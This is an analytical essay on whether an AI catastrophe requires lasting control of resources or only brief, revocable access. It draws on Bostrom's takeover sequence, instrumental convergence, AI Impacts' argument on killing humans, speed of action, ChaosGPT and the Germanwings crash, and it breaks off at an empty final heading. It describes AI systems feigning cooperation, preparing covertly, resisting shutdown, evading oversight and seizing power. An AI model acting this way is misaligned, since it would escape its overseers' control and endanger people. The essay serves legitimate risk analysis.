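# Whether an AI catastrophe requires lasting control of resources or only brief, revocable access

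## Possession, revocable access and the kinds of catastrophe

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Suppose a company gives an agent the login to the cloud account where the company rents computers by the hour. The agent can start machines, run code and spend money, but only until the company closes the account. Now suppose the same program runs on machines that nobody else can reach or switch off. The program is no smarter than before and may have no more computing power, but now nobody can take the machines back.

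People who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about whether a catastrophe requires lasting control of resources. In some accounts, an AI system threatens civilisation only once it holds computers, money, factories or weapons that people cannot recover. In others, it does decisive harm with resources people have lent it, before they withdraw them. The answer affects where to focus prevention. If catastrophe requires lasting control, people can watch for an AI system that is gathering resources and stop it while they still hold most of them. If brief access is enough, the danger begins when somebody grants it, and a system that has gathered no resources could still be dangerous.

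### What counts as possession

*Possession* means control of a resource that others cannot take away in time to matter, regardless of who legally owns it. *Revocable access* is the ability to use a resource that someone else controls and can withdraw. The *principal* is the person or organisation that an AI system acts for and that grants its access, such as the company with the cloud account. A *permission* authorises a given kind of action, such as running code or making a payment, and a principal can grant some permissions while refusing others.

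Legal title is a poor guide to possession. If a future law let an AI system own a bank account, a court could still freeze the account in an afternoon, so for any plan that took longer than that, the system would in effect have only revocable access to the money.

Conversely, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Their test is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes a corporate version in which the AI officially only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. That system has no formal control, but if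 nobody will overrule it in time to stop a given plan, it possesses the corporation for the purposes of that plan.

This may seem to stretch the word "possession", since people who could turn an AI off but choose not to are in a different position from people who can't. A reader's comment on *ai timelines and points of no return*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the case in which people could in theory turn AI systems off but no longer have the geopolitical will. The commenter doubts that this deserves the name "point of no return", since will can fade and come back. The objection is fair, but the words "in time to matter" are the best answer to it. If the will to act returns after a year, that is too late to stop a plan that needed a month, but probably soon enough to stop one that needs twenty years. Possession is therefore relative to a plan, and an AI can possess a data centre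 for the purposes of one plan but not another.

The *window* is the time between the start of a harmful action and the moment somebody actually withdraws access. An agent may have had its cloud account for three years when it first misuses it. If the company closes the account forty minutes later, the window is forty minutes. Noticing the misuse or deciding to act on it does not end the window. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but add that the steps can overlap and that automatic limits can take effect before anyone understands the problem. How long this takes with real systems and how much it helps to tighten permissions are empirical questions.

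### The borrowed match

Suppose a walker in a dry forest borrows a match, lights it and drops it in the undergrowth. For a few seconds, the owner can prevent most of the harm by snatching it back. After ten minutes, the forest will still burn even if the owner takes the match back. Most of the damage happens over the following days, when the walker no longer has any matches.

The *point of no return* is the moment after which withdrawing access no longer prevents the outcome, even if most of the harm is still to come. Anyone who relies on revoking access has to do so before this point. Suppose someone lends a match and takes it back just after the borrower has started a forest fire. Few trees have burnt, but the fire can now spread without the match, although a fire crew may still put it out. Borrowed access is enough for a given harm when the point of no return comes before access is revoked.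 How much possession is worth depends on the same comparison.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make a similar distinction within persistence, their term for the difficulty of interrupting a harm once it is under way. Persistence includes both the difficulty of keeping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already started. They compare interrupting the process to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones back up. Revoking access prevents the AI's further actions, but it stops the process only if the process still depends on those actions. It would end a stream of false messages, for example, but not a forest fire.

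Some writers use "point of no return" more broadly. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* uses it for the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system, while there is still no dangerous access to withdraw. The narrower sense concerns a particular harmful action and a particular grant of temporary access, so it is the relevant one for deciding whether temporary access is enough.

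### Three endpoints

Whether an action has passed its point of no return depends on the outcome being considered. A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of a civilisation. Sotala's rough threshold is serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. Such a catastrophe is recoverable if the survivors can rebuild and go on running their own affairs. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Permanent disempowerment* is the lasting loss of human influence over the future, with or without mass death.

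People arguing about AI risk often treat one of these outcomes as if it implied another. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction, because people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. An argument that extinction would follow has to explain what happens to the last survivors as well as the first victims. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. This outcome does not fit neatly with the others, because it resembles permanent disempowerment but does not require a takeover.

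In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) divides disempowerment into domination, where AI systems have illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Permanent disempowerment is lasting disenfranchisement. Extinction would plausibly cause it, since no one would be left to make decisions. Permanent disempowerment would not necessarily lead to extinction, but it could make extinction more likely. Bales argues that if AI systems with no concern for human flourishing shaped civilisation, humanity would lose a safeguard it now has, which is that people who want the species to continue make many of the decisions.

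Whether an AI system needs lasting control of resources may depend on the kind of catastrophe. For a recoverable catastrophe, the system need not hold anything afterwards, or even exist. Sotala remarks that whoever has authority over the arsenal of a nuclear power could start a third world war with merely human intelligence. Such a person does not own the weapons and can lose the office. This human example does not show that anyone would give an AI system comparable authority, but it does show that someone with revocable access can be able to cause harm on this scale.

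It is harder to say whether extinction requires lasting control or only brief access. Any survivors can respond, so either one brief action must be enough to doom everyone, or the AI must keep acting while people try to stop it. But once everyone is dead, nobody can revoke the AI's access, so an AI that could keep its machines running without people would possess those machines by default.

Permanent disempowerment might not require possession. It seems to by definition, because the people are still there and could try to regain control next year or next century, so something has to defeat every attempt. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. On this account, the things people ultimately want to control include a reliable supply of food, which can fail without anyone else taking it over.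 If the damage were bad enough and permanent, humanity might lose its influence over the future without anyone else gaining it.

The published scenarios offer limited help with this question. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic impact. Eight of the 12 fell into a category they call bounded loss of control, meaning great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. The other four ended in extinction. This small sample is weak evidence that most writers have recoverable harm in mind, and Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They excluded disempowerment as too uncertain, though it is the outcome for which lasting control seems to matter most. For lack of separate data, they also used the same economic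 figure for a scenario's persistence as for its severity. The study therefore lacks the measure needed here, an independent estimate of how hard each harm would be to interrupt.

The established term for the most complete form of possession is a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by Sotala, defines it as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for an AI to achieve "complete world domination". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues apply the term to people as well in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, using it for the position that some experts expect the first company or state with superintelligent AI to reach.

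The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that world domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because ruling, unlike destroying, may require safety from present and future attacks. Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, regardless of who governs afterwards.

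### How current work describes lent access

Work on AI policy has a fairly detailed vocabulary for what principals lend. Stix and colleagues use three terms. The *deployment context* is what an AI system is for and where it operates. A system that transliterates old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets are both used in the military, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or access to email. *Permissions* are the actions its developers authorise it to take through those affordances.

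Affordances and permissions are different, and an AI system can have one without the other. It may be able to open and read a social media site without having permission to post. Or it may have permission to post but no connection to the site, so it can't use the permission until someone supplies the connection.

Some affordances let a system expand its own access. Stix and colleagues mention the ability to create cloud accounts and manage their credentials, which a system could use to allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The access is still revocable as long as the principal can close all the resulting accounts in time, but the principal now has more accounts to find and close.

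The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose writing group includes Stix, uses a close variant that lists criticality, access and permissions. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as energy grids or financial systems. *Access* covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, so it means much the same as "affordances". The report shows why this matters with an example similar to the cloud account above. An AI system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources, or to copy its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's hands, that a customer service chatbot lacks.

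Both vocabularies describe how much access an AI system has better than how readily that access can be revoked. An inventory of affordances and permissions lists what the system can do today, but not how long it would take to revoke each item or what the system could set in motion in the meantime. Stix and colleagues do count limited time to respond among the features of a high-stakes context, and Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But the latter definition groups catastrophes that are recoverable at extreme cost with those that are permanent.

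Stix and colleagues define a state of vulnerability as one in which a capable AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. Their definition doesn't distinguish between resources that can be revoked and those that can't. That is reasonable if revocable access is as dangerous as lasting control, but otherwise it obscures an important difference.

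On one view, an AI catastrophe, or at least a permanent one, requires lasting control of resources, because people can undo whatever an AI system does with things they can take back. On a rival view, brief access is enough if the harm becomes irreversible before anyone revokes that access. On other views, brief access and lasting control are stages of one process, in which an AI system uses the access people lend it to acquire resources they can no longer take back.

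## The view that catastrophe requires lasting control

Three independent arguments support this view. The first is about what a system with a long-term goal has reason to do, and the second is about what its hardware needs to keep running. The third is that, historically, people who seize power have rarely begun by killing everyone they hope to rule.

### Goals that extend into the future

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot to explain why an AI system might resist being shut down, in a 2008 talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An unplugged robot can't play chess, which is a terrible outcome by the standard of its goal, so a robot clever enough to foresee this will act to prevent it, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any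 goal. Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls such tendencies "drives" and predicts that they will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one such goal. An agent whose final goal extends some way into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. But software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, and Bostrom thinks that keeping the final goal unchanged is more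 fundamental for such agents than survival. A developer who can retrain a system therefore threatens its plans as much as one who can switch it off.

An agent with a modest goal may still seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if it loses nothing by doing so and has nothing better to do.

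Revocable access helps an AI system pursue a long-term goal only until people withdraw it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each year that they do. The system then has a 95% chance of still having access after one year, about 36% after twenty years and less than 1% after a century. It can ignore this risk if its task will be finished this afternoon, but if its goal takes a century, it has a strong reason to remove the risk by taking possession of the resources it needs.

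Bostrom does not think the reasoning makes behaviour easy to predict. An agent may not find more resources worth pursuing if they are hard to acquire or if rivals already hold everything within reach. An agent will also help people if that serves its goal best, but Bostrom warns that the same agent would turn on them as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them. If that is right, an agent's good behaviour under revocable access is weak evidence of how it will behave once its access can no longer be revoked.

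In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the thesis supports so much. Gallow uses decision theory to work out how an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom conjectured, towards preserving its desires. But Gallow finds support for only some of Bostrom's list, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. One possible reply is that the models contain no choices much like gathering resources for later use, so they could hardly show a preference for it. The preference for leaving less to chance still bears directly on possession. Lent access leaves a great deal to chance because the principal may change its mind, but so does trying to seize a data centre. Which is riskier depends on how strong the system is and how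 closely people are watching, so it can't be determined from a theorem about random desires.

### Bostrom's takeover sequence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a takeover might unfold. A reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8*, gives the sequence in four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself, and it gradually becomes more useful in that work.
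2. The system becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities shoot up.
3. It forms a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes human control. This is the covert preparation phase.
4. It acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

During the third phase, covert preparation, a slip could lead people to shut the system down while they still can. It begins to act openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. At that point it has what its plan requires, and the great harm comes afterwards. Anyone who accepts this sequence will look for the danger in the third phase, when there may be little visible harm.

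The sequence supports the view less firmly than it first appears to. If open action begins with a strike that removes everyone who could object, the strike itself makes the system's access irrevocable. The AI must be able to keep control afterwards, but brief or limited access might be enough beforehand. Bostrom locates a superintelligence's power mainly in its intelligence and doubts that it would need much physical equipment in advance. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* raises the question of whether a human could seize power in a similar way, using the example of a rogue employee who controls a superintelligence for only a few hours.

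The essay also explains why some people now find the sequence less likely than they did in 2014. Many early writers expected an AI to go from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, leaving every rival behind. Extrapolating from today's language models suggests months or years, according to the essay. Several projects might then advance together, with none far enough ahead to dominate the rest. An older objection comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, who questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

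Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Covert preparation requires nearly the same abilities. The judgement may become outdated as systems change, and Axios notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

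### Why killing everyone might be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well.

The argument begins with AI systems' dependence on the power grid. People run the power plants, and countless parts of the system break and need replacements that somebody has to manufacture. Even if an AI kept the power on, it would still need new chips. By AI Impacts' figures, the chips it runs on last about five to seven years, and making advanced new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few key firms, in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary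 skill is tacit, passed on among engineers through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. If those engineers were killed, the AI's hardware would start to wear out with nobody to replace it.

The chip figure is best read as a limit on how long the AI could last if everything else went well. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay that develops the same argument, estimates that an AI would have to take over some jobs, such as generating power and maintaining grids, within hours or days, and reproduce the rest of the supply chain within a few years at most.

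AI Impacts considers four objections. One is that the AI could work out how to do all this for itself. It might, but it couldn't be confident without trying, and if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce that risk but not remove it, because most people have good hands and still can't do the specialised work.

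The AI would avoid practising first because people would be more likely to notice. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its aims, but it is much easier to tell whether it is manufacturing chips or running its own power grid. This explanation seems to me the weakest part of the argument if people come to use AI for these jobs.

An AI system that a manufacturer used to run its factory would be practicing control of resources openly, and the manufacturer would be pleased with the results. AI Impacts recognizes a version of this danger and warns against asking an AI to test whether it can recreate itself.

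The AI might instead coerce or persuade the people whose skills it needs until it could manage without them. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which is harder than winning over a smaller and less scattered group. If it succeeded, those people would still be alive and under its rule, as the view predicts.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it doomed itself. AI Impacts concedes that the argument depends on the AI having long-term goals, which it might not have. But without them, the AI would have less reason to seize resources and kill people. The remaining possibility is something like murder-suicide, which humans sometimes commit.

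On LessWrong, where the post is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"), readers challenged the argument. One thought that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence, or would at least foresee the problem. This mostly restates the argument, since it still puts independence before the killing. Another expected that the easiest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. The most damaging comment came from a reader who wondered about systems capable enough to do great harm but not capable enough to avoid hurting their own interests. An AI that depends on people has a reason to spare them, but it could still kill them if it misjudges how dependent it is.

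Even an AI that judges correctly takes a risk by preparing. *Extinction Attacks* points out that the longer it spends making sure an attack will succeed, the more chances people have to discover it. If an attack failed after killing 100 million people, and the survivors knew which system was responsible, they would plausibly hunt down every copy. The essay therefore recommends keeping the AI supply chain reliant on human labour and data centres connected to national grids. This would protect people only until there was what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with their machines and industry, that could keep running and multiplying if all humans died.

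### Control first, harm at leisure

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, thinks a study of AI and human extinction by the research organisation RAND examined the wrong event. The study set out four requirements for an AI to cause extinction and found the task very hard. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American that the team had set aside its scepticism about AI and tried to detail how extinction could happen. The Observatory replied that killing every human with a single intervention may be extremely difficult, but that taking power is easier, and whoever has taken it can bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

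Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants.

The sum is correct, but it leaves out most of what made the Dutch surrender. By the time of the raid, the German army had been fighting in the country for four days, and Germany could clearly bomb other cities. The 1,150 deaths showed what the rest of that force could do. An AI that killed the same proportion of humanity, but had no further force to back its threat, might enrage the survivors rather than make them surrender.

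Surrender also requires someone with the authority to offer it. The Dutch commander could order the army to stop fighting, and could expect most of the population to survive the occupation. Nobody has that authority over humanity, and people who believed that an AI meant to exterminate them later would have little reason to surrender.

The German occupation of the Netherlands shows that control can be easy to gain, but it is a poor example of lasting control. The Dutch government carried on from London, and German rule ended within five years because states that had not surrendered won the war. To rule out a similar rescue, an AI would first have to subdue every state.

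Other cases support different conclusions. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, one person noted that the Soviet Union lost much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and recovered. Another cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that the conquests owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies, and a later commenter replied that an AI could have human allies too. The Spanish conquests are the better analogy because the invaders were few and their rule lasted for centuries, though they were humans who could live off the land they conquered. History supports the modest claim that gaining control can take far fewer deaths than extinction, but it doesn't show whether an AI could gain control.

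A story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how rule could also remove the problem of suicide. Two AI systems declare themselves the new government, and a world war follows between the people who accept them and the people who don't. The survivors lead pleasant lives under AI control while the AI systems build a robot economy that needs no humans. The survivors don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate such things. The AI systems exterminate them only after building this economy.

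A secure ruler would not necessarily do this. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons it might: the AI could use the resources that living things contain, and people left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses economic theory to argue that even a misaligned, acquisitive AI stronger than humanity might hold back. If people can flee, unrestrained plunder leaves less to take later. If they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and a patient AI may then do better by paying them in advance. The paper also identifies three conditions that together leave humanity badly off, one of which is that people have no way to leave. The AI's restraint depends on it wanting what people produce. A ruler with a self-contained economy would no longer have that reason to spare people, or the fear of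 dooming itself by killing them.

### What the arguments assume, and the outcomes they cover

This view assumes that the AI has long-term goals, has an interest in its own survival or that of something that shares its goals, and aims at permanent rule. An AI that does great harm while finishing a short task need not meet any of these conditions. The same is true of an AI that follows the instructions of a person bent on destruction, since that person supplies the aim and may not care what happens to the system afterwards.

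Even if their assumptions are correct, these arguments concern what a far-sighted AI would have reason to do, and don't establish what it could do with brief, revocable access. The Observatory's argument shows that lasting control would be enough to cause extinction, given time. To show that lasting control is necessary, it would also have to rule out quicker routes that need only brief access, even if those routes are harder.

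The argument from future goals applies most directly to permanent disempowerment. An AI that needs its resources for a century has to stop people from taking them back for that long. The argument extends to extinction only if people remain a threat or are made of material the AI can use, and it does not cover recoverable catastrophes.

AI Impacts' argument is about extinction, and it gives less reassurance about milder catastrophes. An AI could kill a large part of humanity and leave enough engineers to maintain its machines, although a supply chain with so few key firms might not survive even that. *Extinction Attacks* adds that an attack might do permanent damage without coming close to extinction. Suppose an attack left humanity four times as powerful as the AI, but the AI's power then doubled every year while humanity's doubled every ten years. The AI would draw level in a little over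 two years. Many people would have survived the attack but lost their chance to recover control.

The argument that an AI would first have to take control covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, since the takeover would itself disempower humanity, whatever the AI did next. The argument does not cover catastrophes from which humanity could recover.

None of the three deals well with the possibility that people lose influence without any AI intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes AI systems outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials, until even necessities become hard to afford in an economy that looks rich. Markets might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, because other uses of the resources paid better. People could not then take back the resources in time to matter, so the outcome would involve something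 very like possession. But no AI system would have needed to plan this outcome, conceal anything or care about its own survival.

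## The view that brief borrowed access is enough

The arguments for lasting control are mostly about what a far-sighted AI system would want. The rival argument is about the actions themselves and how long each one takes. It has four steps:

1. Some actions cannot be undone once they pass a point of no return.
2. Some of these actions reach that point before people manage to withdraw access.
3. An AI system may have permission to take such an action, or may be able to trigger it through people or machines that do.
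4. After that point, the system needs nothing more. It can lose its computers, its money and its login, and the outcome still follows.

If all four steps hold for even one catastrophic action, a catastrophe does not require lasting control. The fourth step follows from the definition of a point of no return, and the first is hard to dispute, since some damage, such as a house burning down, cannot be undone. The argument therefore depends on the second and third steps, and on whether any action that satisfies them does enough damage. It also implies that some uses of AI are not what the researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, in which no small number of an AI's decisions matter much.

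Sienicki and Sienicki accept that not every serious failure requires a system to keep operating. They note that a system can run for years under tight constraints, while one brief action could have lasting consequences.

The third step also covers what a system can cause indirectly. A system that can only read a database cannot alter it, but its output may persuade a person or feed into another system with broader permissions. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI with no robotic body could still do great harm by manipulating people. If a manager acts on an AI's false report, the resulting order rests on the manager's own authority, so revoking the AI's access afterwards does not cancel it.

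### Who would act without a future to protect

AI Impacts' argument that an AI might doom itself by killing everyone applies only to an AI with something to lose. Survival may not matter to at least three kinds of system: one with a short-term or badly specified goal, one carrying out a person's destructive wish, and one that malfunctions.

An agent whose goal is to get the highest possible score by five o'clock loses nothing, by the standard of that goal, if its principal shuts it down at six. If the score leaves out what people care about, the agent might do something terrible at four to raise it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call this "proxy gaming", in which people give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want and it finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose. In one of Bengio's examples, people ask an AI to fix climate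 change and it kills a large part of humanity, because the instructions were unclear about what counted as harm and people were the main obstacle.

Sienicki and Sienicki show when a small error in a system's goal causes only a small loss. Suppose people could score every possible course of action by both the goal they wrote down and the goal they meant, and the two scores never differed by more than ε. The course that scores best on the written goal would then be at most 2ε worse on the intended goal than the best one available, because the written goal can overrate the chosen course by at most ε and underrate a better one by at most ε. This holds only if the limit applies to every course of action, including untested ones. An error that looks tiny in tests may be enormous for an unusual action that a powerful system discovers later.

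A short horizon makes a system indifferent to being shut down, whether or not its goal is faulty. Some of Bengio's routes to a rogue AI instead produce systems that would want to survive. One is wireheading, in which an AI learns to cheat so that it receives its reward directly. Bengio compares this to a laboratory animal that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it dies for lack of food and water, but he suggests that a wireheaded AI might do anything to keep receiving its reward, which gives it a strong reason to stay switched on. Another route is competition between developers, which could favour increasingly autonomous systems until survival became the main goal of one of them. Systems like these would want lasting control.

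A person may also supply the destructive aim. Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the necessary skill to build one in order to destroy humanity or part of it. Hatred, cults and psychotic episodes already lead some people to kill, but the damage is limited because such people are fairly rare and generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A powerful AI that anyone could instruct would give them the means. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world but came nowhere near having the means. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800.

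In 2023, a month after the release of the language model GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its failure to a lack of ability, so the failure is weak evidence that more capable systems would be safe. Its instructions also included establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, so whoever wrote them wanted the AI to have lasting control as well, but someone else could easily leave out those two goals.

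*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* sorts possible extinctions by who intended to kill. In three of its five categories, people intend the killing, acting as states, institutions or individuals. The AI's interest in surviving matters little in such cases, though the people's interest may matter a great deal, since most governments that start a war hope to survive it.

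A malfunctioning system can do harm without having a harmful aim. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI, while tidying some code, accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model to write uplifting text. The model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text instead, and nobody stopped it until morning. A system with a fault like this isn't hiding a plan or protecting its future, but it isn't aiming at a catastrophe either, so it would have to be connected to something dangerous already to cause one. A person who wants destruction is the more serious worry, because they don't care what happens next and the AI can supply the competence.

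### The argument from speed

These actors matter only if they can finish before somebody stops them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* gives a general reason to think they might. Advances in AI may make events move very quickly, and people have less control over faster events because they need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. Events could eventually move so fast that people play almost no part in them, and a future people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad by their standards.

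AI Impacts compares this to stopping a car. The stopping distance includes how far the car travels while the driver reacts, as well as how far it travels while braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and the driver takes a second and a half to react. The car covers 45 metres before the driver touches the brakes, so even brakes that stopped it instantly would not save someone standing 40 metres ahead.

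A company that can close an agent's account with one click can stop the agent almost immediately, but only after someone notices a reason to. If the agent works a hundred times faster than the employee it replaced, it can do a hundred times as much before anyone reacts, even if the company reacts as quickly as it would have to the employee.

AI Impacts distinguishes several versions of the argument. AI systems might act faster than the people they replace, developers might produce new AI systems unusually fast, AI might speed up the invention of other technologies such as weapons, or society might change faster as a result. Only the first bears directly on whether whoever granted an AI system access can revoke it in time. The others make it harder for institutions to keep up, which could take years to do harm.

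AI Impacts also lists objections, and the most relevant is that AI will probably make it faster to detect dangers and respond to them. For example, a car can brake automatically, and software can suspend an account without waiting for a person. This objection is strong when people know in advance what a dangerous action looks like, but weaker when the action resembles the system's ordinary work, because an automatic limit strict enough to catch it would also interrupt that work.

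Speed is also harmless if people can repair the result. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. It happened too fast for people to prevent, but the market quickly recovered.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The airline had lent him control of the aircraft, as it does with every pilot, and he misused it for about ten minutes. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders and radio recordings.

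| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the descent began |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | The captain leaves the cockpit | 29 seconds before |
| 9:30:53 | The co-pilot sets the autopilot to descend | 0 |
| 9:33:47 | An air traffic controller queries the altitude and gets no answer | 2 min 54 s |
| 9:34:31 | The buzzer sounds for someone asking to enter the cockpit | 3 min 38 s |
| 9:35:32 | Knocking on the cockpit door begins | 4 min 39 s |
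| 9:38:38 | A military controller begins calling the aircraft | 7 min 45 s |
| 9:39:30 | Violent blows on the door begin | 8 min 37 s |
| 9:41:06 | The aircraft hits the ground | 10 min 13 s |

At 9:41 the air force ordered a fighter jet to take off. It left the ground at 9:48 and flew over the area at 10:01, twenty minutes after the crash.

A controller was asking questions within three minutes and someone was at the cockpit door within four, but nobody could get in. Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stop attackers, and this one also locked out the captain. BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It considered designs that would let the crew in against the wishes of whoever was inside, but recommended none because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat. Measures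 that protect lent control from outsiders can therefore make it harder for those who lent it to take it back.

His authority to fly could also have been withdrawn before the flight. The co-pilot had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. He became ill again in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of his doctors told the aviation authorities, not all of his sick notes reached the airline, and the pilots who flew with him reported no concerns. He was unfit to fly under the rules, but he kept flying because nobody with the power to stop him knew he was unfit.

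BEA found that, for this reason, neither the authorities nor the airline could have kept him off the flight that day. Victims' relatives later sued the German aviation authority, arguing that nobody had monitored his mental health closely enough (Walsroder Zeitung, *Klage der Germanwings-Hinterbliebenen*, 2026). They lost in October 2026 (Patzig, *Gericht urteilt an Hinterbliebenen von 149 Todesopfern vorbei*, 2026).

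Another possible warning came that morning on the flight to Barcelona. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot several times selected the same very low altitude he would use later. BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal. The aircraft was already descending normally, so its path did not change, and French controllers' screens did not yet display the altitude a pilot had selected.

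Someone who thinks catastrophe requires possession could argue that this case supports their view, because nobody could take the aircraft back in time and so the co-pilot possessed it for those ten minutes. For most of the descent, the captain could probably have saved everyone by getting back to the controls, whereas the forest fire spreads even after the owner has recovered the match. But the co-pilot did not have to gather any resources to get control, and he needed it only until the crash because he had no use for anything afterwards. The case supports the claim that someone indifferent to survival can do irreversible harm with authority that others lent him and meant to be able to withdraw.

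The airliner crash does not support the claim that such harm can be global. An airliner can do only limited damage, and another hour at the controls would not have turned the crash into a catastrophe for civilisation. One case in which withdrawing access failed also does not show how often withdrawal fails. The physical details may not apply to AI either, since a company can close a cloud account without breaking down a door.

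### Whether local harm can become global

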